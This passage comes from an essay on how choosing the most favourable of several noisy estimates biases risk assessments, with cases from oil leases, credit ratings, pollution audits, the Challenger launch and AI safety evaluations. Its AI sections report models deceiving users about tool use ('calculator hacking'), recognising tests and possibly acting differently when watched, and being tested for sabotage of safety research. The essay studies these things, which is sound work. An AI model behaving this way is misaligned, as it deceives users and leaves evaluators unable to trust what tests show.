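At least one company, Atlantic Richfield, made the correction explicitly. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the company used essentially the same bidding model for the next 35 years, and that the model predicted reasonably well how many leases the company would win and what they would cost. Capen was describing a method he invented, and spending is easier to predict than oil. Still, his account shows that a firm can build a discount into its procedures instead of relying on each manager to remember it.

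### Software contracts

Buyers of custom software often choose the cheapest of several bids, each based on an estimate of the work involved. In *Over-Optimism in Software Development Projects*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2005) argued that such contracts tend to go to the firms that most underestimate the work. Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* summarises their simulation, in which every firm aimed for a 25% profit. When five competent firms bid and the lowest bid won, the winner still made a substantial loss in several realistic scenarios.

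Jørgensen and Carelius (2004), in *An empirical study of software project bidding*, obtained bids from 35 companies for one contract. The client hired four of them to build the same system separately. Three, chosen wholly or partly for their price, overran their cost estimates by 130% to 174%. The fourth, chosen mainly for competence, overran by 15%, but its price was more than seven times that of the cheapest. Four projects can't separate the effect of optimism from that of skill. The bids are more informative. Companies that had been involved early, and so probably understood the project better, bid 70% more on average than those that joined later. If AI assessors are similar, the lowest risk estimate may come from the team that knows the system least, though nobody has shown this for AI.

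A low bid can also reflect a real advantage, such as a better design. Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for how much of a bidder's apparent advantage is real. Suppose estimates are right on average, vary twice as much as actual costs and have a 0.6 correlation with them. Then only 30% (0.6 × 0.5) of the apparent advantage is real. If the winner's estimate is half the average, the work will cost about 85% of the average, so the client gets a cheaper project than usual but pays far more than the estimate.

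Jørgensen then examined 111,487 small projects from an online marketplace, all worth at least $100 and with more than one bidder. Among providers with similar records, choosing one whose bid was 25% below the average raised the odds of failure by 9%, which would raise the average project's chance of failure from 28% to about 30%. Clients who focused on price also tended to pick providers with worse records, which affected failure more than the low bids did. The effect of low bids was modest in this sample, and some of it may come from clients who manage projects badly, although allowing for clients' past failures changed the result little.

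Under a fixed-price contract, the provider should bear the cost of its own optimism. In practice, a provider that is losing money can cut corners on whatever the contract doesn't specify, leaving the client with poor software. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, found little awareness among providers that selection alone can make winning estimates too low.

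### Bids and release decisions

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to work out what winning would imply about the other bidders' estimates, but a developer can read the other assessments. Judging by the open auctions, seeing them should reduce the error, though beginners still lost money in those auctions.

AI developers get much worse feedback than the students or oil companies. The students learned the true value within minutes, and an oil company finds out when it drills. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model's true risk of causing serious harm is 1% and the lowest of five assessments puts it at 0.26%. The chance that 100 such models are released and none causes serious harm is 37% if the risk for each is 1%, and 77% if it is 0.26%. Even a hundred uneventful releases would therefore be weak evidence that the low estimates were right. A few developers release models repeatedly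 and may develop rules of thumb, but new models can bring new dangers, and the executives' rules failed when the setting changed.

AI developers also differ from oil companies in who bears the losses. An oil company that overpays for a dry tract loses its own money, and if it does this often, it must bid less or leave the business. Much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on the public, so the developer has less reason to correct an optimistic assessment and may stay in business without correcting it. The findings about how people reason therefore apply to AI better than the evidence that oil companies learned to protect themselves.

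People may also change their estimates in response to a correction. A geologist at a major oil company told Kagel that its bidding department had begun to bid so far below the geologists' estimates that the company won very few tracts. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates. This is one person's story, but if a developer routinely adjusted its teams' risk estimates upwards, teams keen to release a model might begin to report lower ones.

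## What credit ratings and outside audits show

Firms usually pay the rating agencies and auditors that assess them, and can often choose which ones to hire. In this respect, AI assessors are more like rating agencies and auditors than like bidders in an auction. But it is seldom possible to tell from a record of favourable assessments why they were favourable. A firm may have picked the most favourable of several honest assessments, hired an assessor it knew to be lenient, or pressed an assessor to change its findings.

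### Securities with one rating or two

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. Losses fell on the lowest tranche first, so rating agencies could give the top tranches AAA, the best grade, even when the loans were risky. A bank that disliked an agency's rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating secret.

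If the agencies were honest and banks hid the worst ratings, tranches with a single rating should have done worse than others, because some would have had a bad rating that was hidden. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 tranches by comparing their ratings at issue with those of January 2008. Among tranches of the same type and year, those with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, against an average downgrade rate of 18%. Without the adjustment for type and year, tranches with one rating had the lowest downgrade rate (13%, compared with 16% for two ratings and 22% for three). For tranches that started at AAA, the estimated difference was 13.8 points in one version of the analysis, but 7.7 points and not statistically significant in another.

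Standard & Poor's (S&P) had issued 70% of the ratings on tranches rated by only one agency, and the tranches it alone had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. Its model for pools of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently, which analysts at the securities firm Wachovia called implausible in 2005. When S&P revised its criteria that December, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of those deals had ratings only from S&P. This suggests that banks sought out a lenient method and did not merely benefit from chance errors. Benmelech and Dlugosz still doubt that ratings shopping explains the collapse in ratings, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings.

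Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite for single ratings. They studied 2,790 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt sold in tranches and often contain tranches of other pools. S&P and Moody's had both rated 85% of the AAA capital. Investors demanded a yield about 0.05 percentage points higher when only one of the two had rated a CDO, so they treated a missing rating as bad news, much as the unravelling argument says they should. They were wrong to do so, because the odds of an event of default, such as a missed interest payment, were only 0.28 times as high for these CDOs as for those with both ratings, and 0.37 times as high after an adjustment for the initial yield. However, only 11% of the CDOs had just one of the two ratings, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

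Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' model inputs for 716 CDOs to find out why a second rating was worth so little. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57%. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other did too for 96% of the capital. The agencies closed the gap with adjustments outside their models. If Moody's model allowed a AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically added about 7 points to its own figure. In the reverse case, Moody's added 3.5.

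CDOs with larger upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades. Although an agency could have good reasons for an adjustment, such as a skilled manager, Griffin and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the agencies were catering, or bending their standards to keep business. Eric Kolchinsky, who had led Moody's team for such deals, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one deal. The banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

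Catering also hides the evidence of noise. The published CDO ratings disagreed so little that anyone using their disagreement to estimate the winner's curse would have found almost none.

The conflict between the two studies may come partly from their data. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at tranches held inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010. *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) reports both patterns among mortgage-backed securities. Below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than those with several, which fits rating shopping. Of the AAA securities, 93% had two or three ratings, and these agreed 97% of the time. An earlier abstract, which the Tinbergen Institute (2013) posted for a seminar, suggests that agencies were accommodating investors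 who could buy only tranches with several AAA ratings.

Shopping therefore seems to matter most where one good assessment is enough, and catering where buyers insist on several. If buyers of AI systems began to demand two clearances, the second might add little safety. None of these studies can measure how much of the inflation came purely from the winner's curse, because outsiders don't know which ratings the banks hid.

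### Companies that change auditors

Company auditors can issue an unfavourable opinion, such as a warning that the company may not survive. It is hard to tell whether companies avoid such opinions by changing auditors, because troubled companies are the most likely to try. Suppose a failing company has a 70% chance of a warning from its present auditor and a 50% chance from a new one. Switching lowers its chance of a warning by 20 percentage points, but it will still get one far more often than healthy companies that keep their auditors. Simply comparing companies that switch with those that don't would therefore suggest that switching doesn't help.

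In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) predicted what opinion each British company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditor. The predicted opinions were unfavourable more often than the actual ones, which suggests that companies shopped successfully. Some did so by keeping their existing auditor, which can also be opinion-shopping if the auditor is amenable, as the American Accounting Association points out in *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019).

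In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the method to American companies in 1996–98 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals. Those dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, when a company presumably has a better idea of what its auditor will write. In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, Newton, Persellin and colleagues found similar shopping for opinions on companies' internal financial controls, mainly where audit firms compete hard for clients. In *Opinion-shopping*, Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) found that companies in Spain shopped successfully between audit firms but not between individual partners.

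All these results depend on predictions of opinions that no auditor wrote. A more favourable opinion may also be more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm and received better opinions about their survival. The researchers concluded that these companies mostly wanted larger offices with relevant expertise. Later outcomes are therefore better evidence of harm than the opinion itself. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* summarises a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, which linked opinion shopping to a greater likelihood of audit reporting failures. This is still a correlation, since the companies chose their own auditors.

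### A trial with pollution auditors

In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a lottery decided which factories could choose their auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. This happened even though no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years running and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

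Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this rule. They randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
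- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it.

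| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than colleges found a pollutant within its limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

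Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up data in the old reports to show plants as narrowly compliant, which would attract less attention than a violation and cost less than measuring properly. In those reports, 78% of the passing particulate readings were at 75–100% of the limit. If auditors had measured honestly and retested each plant until it passed, the share should have been about 46%, as it was among the colleges' passing readings.

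In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement either. The same assessor can be fairly reliable under one arrangement and unreliable under another, so a good reputation is limited evidence of how reliable an assessor will be on different terms.

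About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The size of this effect is uncertain, because capping a few extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern probably arose because more honest reports changed what plants did mainly where they expected the regulator to act. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

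The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements all started together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better work, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win them clients. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution under the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. This suggests that the bonus helped, although the comparison is between two periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

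The trial isolates the effect of changing auditors' incentives. It provides little evidence about the pure winner's curse, which can arise even when every assessor is honest.

The repeat measurements are also harder to apply to AI. A college can measure a chimney's smoke again ten days later, but nobody can measure a 1% chance of serious harm that way. A second team could repeat the tests behind a risk estimate. That would expose invented results, but not necessarily an over-optimistic reading of real ones.

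### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing the crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

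Estimates for the main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight, also differed widely. NASA's managers put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The geometric mean of the four is nearly 50 times the lowest figure. Large random errors could explain this gap, but the parties with the most to gain from a reliable engine also gave the lowest figures. Feynman thought the managers either gave their figure to reassure the government, which funded NASA, or believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

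The managers rejected the failure rate of past launches as a starting point. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care could achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. Shrinkage towards any of these figures would have greatly raised the managers' estimate of the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

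Challenger is a case of decision-makers relying on their own optimistic figure, since Feynman does not describe anyone collecting these estimates and choosing the lowest. People studied the case because it ended in disaster, so although it shows that a favourable estimate can prevail over better-founded ones, it does not show how often this happens.

Officials had also treated warning signs as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. The erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. Officials also cited the success of the earlier flights as evidence of safety, but 24 flights were very weak evidence. The chance that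 all 24 would return safely was 79% if the engineers' estimate of the risk was right, and almost 100% if the managers' was.

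## How far assessments of AI risk disagree

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the shuttle's risk by a factor of 1,000. How much people disagree about AI risk depends mainly on what they are estimating. One developer's forecasts of how often its chatbot would misbehave in ordinary use were wrong by a factor of about two on average, while estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction commonly differ by a factor of 100 or more. With these spreads, the lowest of five estimates would be too low by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 3.5 for everyday misbehaviour and 15 to 210 for extinction. Both ranges are rough because few studies have had several teams independently assess the same risk of the same model.

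### Joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI institutes has come closest to such a study. It published joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later ones. For most of this work, Singapore's institute ran the models, while the others translated the prompts and marked the answers. The exercises therefore show how much a result depends on who marks it, but not how much fully independent teams would disagree.

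*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which a language model and human annotators both judged whether two chatbots' answers were acceptable. The language model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the language model judged it acceptable.

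Disagreement was greater in the third exercise, which tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one language-model judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another disagreed on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

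According to the human annotators, the better of the two agents behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average. Suppose a judge disagrees with a quarter of their verdicts, and in four-fifths of those cases it passes a task they failed. It would then pass 61% of tasks, and the reported failure rate would drop from 54% to 39%. An institute that relied on this judge would report over a quarter fewer failures than one that had people read the same transcripts.

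The human verdicts aren't certain either. Annotators sometimes judged the same transcript differently, and they had to settle questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it. Canada's and France's contributions give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57% and 60%. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), the Singapore and Korean institutes ran a further test of data leaks in routine tasks partly because of such inconsistencies.

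In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia did run models separately. They gave two models hacking puzzles and varied the settings. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) added almost no successes. The choice of puzzle collection mattered most. Two teams using the same collection should therefore get similar results if they test thoroughly. A team that tries each puzzle only once may get different results, because on about half the puzzles in the easier collection, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

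### Differences in effort and in tests

The skill of the testers can matter far more than the settings. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better workflow, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt. The example was chosen to show how badly a test can fall short, so the gap is not typical.

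Errors of this kind also go in only one direction. A successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed one doesn't prove that it can't. Averaging 5% and 71% would make no sense, because 71% is closer to the truth. The formula for the winner's curse assumes that assessors err in both directions, so it understates the danger of relying on the lowest capability result.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms, and Anthropic's Claude models scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a tactful redirection as a failure. This grader was too strict, unlike most of those in the institutes' exercises, and its mistakes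 lowered Claude's scores more than those of OpenAI's models.

Claude did very well on another test, which replayed conversations that human testers had designed to make OpenAI's models break their instructions. OpenAI had expected this, since the test targeted its own models' weaknesses. A developer that builds tests from its own model's failures will tend to make rival models look safer by comparison.

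Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but wrote that OpenAI's other models "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. The companies broadly agreed about o3, but their results can't be used to set a value for σ, because they used different tests and OpenAI said it was not trying to estimate real-world likelihoods.

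The UK AI Security Institute tested pre-release versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for a tendency to sabotage safety research. It used its own methods, so any difference from Anthropic's findings could come from the difference in methods as well as from chance. The same problem arises whenever assessors get conflicting results for the same model, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

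### Forecasts compared with what happened

A better measurement of σ comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which OpenAI checked its forecasts after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the rate at which the new model misbehaved in these replies, for example by deceiving the user about its use of tools. After the release, they measured the same rate in real conversations with the new model.

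Across three releases, the forecasts missed by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the researchers based the forecasts on an older public collection of chats, which outsiders can also use, the average factor was 2.44. For misaligned behaviour such as deception, it was 3.1 if the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't. If errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, these averages correspond to standard deviations (σ) of about 0.26, 0.39 and 0.47 orders of magnitude. The table shows what would happen if five assessors made errors of these sizes and a developer used the lowest estimate.

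| Basis of the forecast | σ | Lowest of five too low by, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent private conversations | 0.26 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Public conversations | 0.39 | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Public conversations, reasoning hidden | 0.47 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

The true bias could easily be larger, because a few forecasts were much worse than the average suggests. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If σ were 0.26, a miss that large would be five standard deviations out and would almost never occur. The researchers also used the same grader before and after release, so they couldn't detect any misbehaviour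 that it consistently overlooks.

Outsiders lack recent private conversations, which makes their forecasts noisier and so more likely to be the lowest. If σ is 0.26 for a developer's team and 0.39 for each of two outside teams, and no team is biased, the developer's team gives the lowest estimate only 30% of the time. A low outside figure may therefore reflect poor access, even though readers might trust it more for being independent.

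None of these figures apply directly to rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a sample of one million. If five teams each drew a separate sample of that size, there would be a 61% chance that none of them would see the failure. A reader might then mistake their agreement for strong evidence of safety.

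### Why assessors err in the same direction

Measuring the error correlation ρ requires several assessors judging the same cases, with a known answer for each. Williams and colleagues had a later count to check against but only one team, and the institutes could compare their several judges only with human opinion. These studies therefore don't provide a value for ρ, although there is good evidence that assessors share errors.

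Shared tests are one source of shared errors. In one of the hacking puzzles, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model could have worked around many of these faults, but the results may still understate what the tested models could do. Every team that downloads the same puzzles gets the same faults, so all of them are likely to underestimate a model's hacking ability.

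Teams that use the same method can also share its flaws. Williams and colleagues found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT. Without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. At least 70% of the error in the calculator-hacking forecast, on a log scale, therefore came from the simulation, and another team using the same software would have made nearly the same mistake.

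Using language models as graders makes this worse. Arbuzov cites evidence that a jury of models from different families matches human judgments better than a single strong model, but also that the models' errors are correlated. In his example of twelve judges with closely correlated biases, averaging their scores removes hardly any of the bias but cuts the random noise to 29% of a single judge's, so their verdict would look misleadingly steady.

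Perhaps the most worrying source of shared bias is that models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions, and the result does not show that it behaves differently in tests. But in tests for scheming, the model's own reasoning included a statement that it was probably in a test 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

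Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but only half as often when it recognises a test. If it recognises nearly all tests, every team's measurements will centre on about 0.5%. If the teams' other errors are independent, with σ at 0.26, the lowest of five reports would typically be about 0.25%. If the developer used the average instead, half of the shortfall from the true 1% would remain, on a log scale.

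Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that invented personal details for a fake identity and then said that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the request was real. They counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. The direction of this bias may therefore differ between models and tests.

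Simulated deployment avoids much of the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The method works best with data that only the developer has.

### Forecasters

People who forecast the long-run risks of AI disagree far more than people who measure today's models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

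The blogger titotal (2026) notes in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. A government that relied on the superforecasters' extinction figure would use an estimate 2.8 times lower than the geometric mean of the two medians.

Individual forecasters differ much more than these medians do. Using several surveys, titotal estimates the spread at about two orders of magnitude and argues that it is at least one. Because this spread measures disagreement, the formula needs no separate value for ρ. The lowest of five forecasts would be too low by a factor of 15 if the spread is one order of magnitude, and by a factor of 210 if it is two. These factors exclude any bias the forecasters share.

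Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts of extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute has checked some of its forecasts of AI progress. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025.

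Since both groups erred in the same direction, averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. The group with the lower extinction estimate in 2022 forecast AI progress less accurately than the experts did. This is a reason to give its extinction estimate less weight, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too low, because predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting the harm it will cause.

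For instance, a superforecaster might arrive at 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance that AI capable of threatening humanity will exist by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it will cause extinction if it does exist. If such AI became certain to arrive, the estimate would rise only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' median, so most of the disagreement would be about what happens after the AI exists. Faster progress could also raise the risk of extinction once such AI exists, by leaving less time to prepare, but checking forecasts of progress doesn't test whether it would.

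### Are the highest estimates too high?

The optimizer's curse can also exaggerate a risk if a researcher estimates the danger of many threats to humanity and concentrates on the one that looks worst. This could make leading estimates of existential risk tens of thousands of times too high, according to titotal.

The argument rests on a simulation in which a researcher considers 100 threats, none with a true risk below one in 10 million. The true risks follow a power law, a distribution in which large values are more common than under a bell curve. In this one, a risk above 1% is ten times rarer than one above 0.1%. The researcher's errors are unbiased on a log scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the threat that looks worst by a factor of 60,000. With only ten threats, the factor is around 1,000.

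This effect exaggerates speculative threats the most. In another version, the researcher's errors have a spread of one order of magnitude for half the threats and two for the other half. The worst-looking threat in the more uncertain half typically appears 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking one in the other half, but is actually a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, and titotal points out that uncertainty alone could produce a gap of this size.

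How much to lower an estimate depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In this model, Bayes' rule lowers an estimate by about 2.3·(α−1)·σ² orders of magnitude until it nears the assumed minimum. The parameter α measures how quickly larger risks become rarer, and the simulation sets it to 2. With an α of 1.5, a risk above 1% is only about three times rarer than one above 0.1%. The table shows the typical true risk behind an estimate of 10%.

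| Spread of errors, in orders of magnitude | True risk, α = 2 | True risk, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.00004% | 0.001% |

The correction is modest if estimates are accurate to within half an order of magnitude, and enormous if they are as noisy as titotal assumes. Combining forecasts improves accuracy only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Suppose a group's average estimate is 10%, each member's errors have a spread of two orders of magnitude, and α is 2. With 16 independent members, the spread of the average is only half an order of magnitude, so the typical true risk is 2.7%. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical true risk is about 0.0005% even with an unlimited number of members.

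It therefore matters whether the estimates for AI are independent, and people disagree about this. According to titotal, a small, close-knit community overestimated the danger early on and passed its error to others. A commenter, Jack_S, replies that people from different backgrounds identified the danger independently, and that evidence about how AI systems behave has accumulated since. Both accounts could be partly true, and the surveys can't distinguish between them, because people who share an error also agree with each other.

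Other critics object to the assumed distribution of true risks. The simulation starts with only a one in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1%. Anyone who starts from that assumption will dismiss almost every high estimate. One critic thought that real threats differ more than this and that errors are smaller, so titotal reran the simulation with α and the spread both set to 1.5. The median overestimate fell but was still more than 100-fold. Titotal considers the choice of a power law the most likely weak point, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no data to fit.

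The argument gives a good reason to distrust a high estimate for one speculative threat picked from a long list, but its factor of 50,000 comes mostly from its assumptions. It also concerns how people choose which threats to worry about, not how a developer decides whether to release a particular model. A company could use the highest estimate when it chooses which danger to study and the lowest when it decides whether its model is safe enough. It would then tend to exaggerate the first risk and understate the second, and the two errors would cancel only by coincidence.

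## How AI test results hold up after selection

Researchers can easily check a model's test score with new questions, but they can't yet check a forecast of human extinction. If a developer chose the model for its first score, the average drop on the new questions directly measures the winner's curse. In recent experiments with language models, the drop ranged from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points, depending mainly on how many questions the first test had.

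### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions, tools or code. Such a system proposes several changes, scores each on a small test, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied how much of the measured gain is real.

In the model, the changes proposed in one round share part of their measurement error, because the system compares them with the same current version on the same questions. As with correlated assessors, only the part of the error specific to each change affects which one looks best. If true effects have a standard deviation of s and these specific errors have a standard deviation of e, a share s²/(s²+e²) of the winner's measured lead over the average proposal is real.

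Suppose s is 3 points, and e is 6 points on a 16-question test and 1.5 points on a 256-question test. With four proposals, the winner on the small test leads the average proposal by 6.9 points, of which only 1.4 are real. The winner on the large test leads by only 3.5 points, but 2.8 of them are real, twice the improvement from the small test.

Requiring a change to beat the current version adds another bias. If a change does harm equal to one standard deviation of the measurement noise, it passes only when noise in its favor exceeds the harm, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured effect is too high by 1.5 standard deviations on average.

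Hu and Tang had small versions of Alibaba's open Qwen models start with a one-sentence instruction and write four new versions of it in each round. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying bank customers' requests and solving school maths problems. The researchers also scored versions on 600 questions not used in the selection. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace.

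| Questions in the selection test | Overstatement of changes accepted in round 1 | Model's prediction for round 1 | Overstatement after 11–20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

The predictions were good on average but missed by up to six points on individual tasks. The growth over later rounds comes from reusing the same questions. On the bank requests, systems with 16 questions scored 12.5 points higher on those questions, while their accuracy on the 600 other questions fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

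Larger selection tests also led to better systems on one task. When the selection test had 256 questions instead of 16, the smaller model's real gain in classifying questions rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. There was no clear difference on the maths problems.

The problem also occurs outside the researchers' own setup, in GEPA, an existing tool for optimising instructions. When GEPA selected on 16 questions in the question task, its internal scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On the bank requests they showed a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2, and on the maths problems they showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was slightly worse. GEPA uses these scores only to choose between programs, and its developers' published results came from separate tests.

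Stricter rules for accepting changes, including statistical tests and a Bayesian correction, didn't produce better final systems than keeping whichever version scored higher. Testing the first and latest versions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although the typical error was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5.

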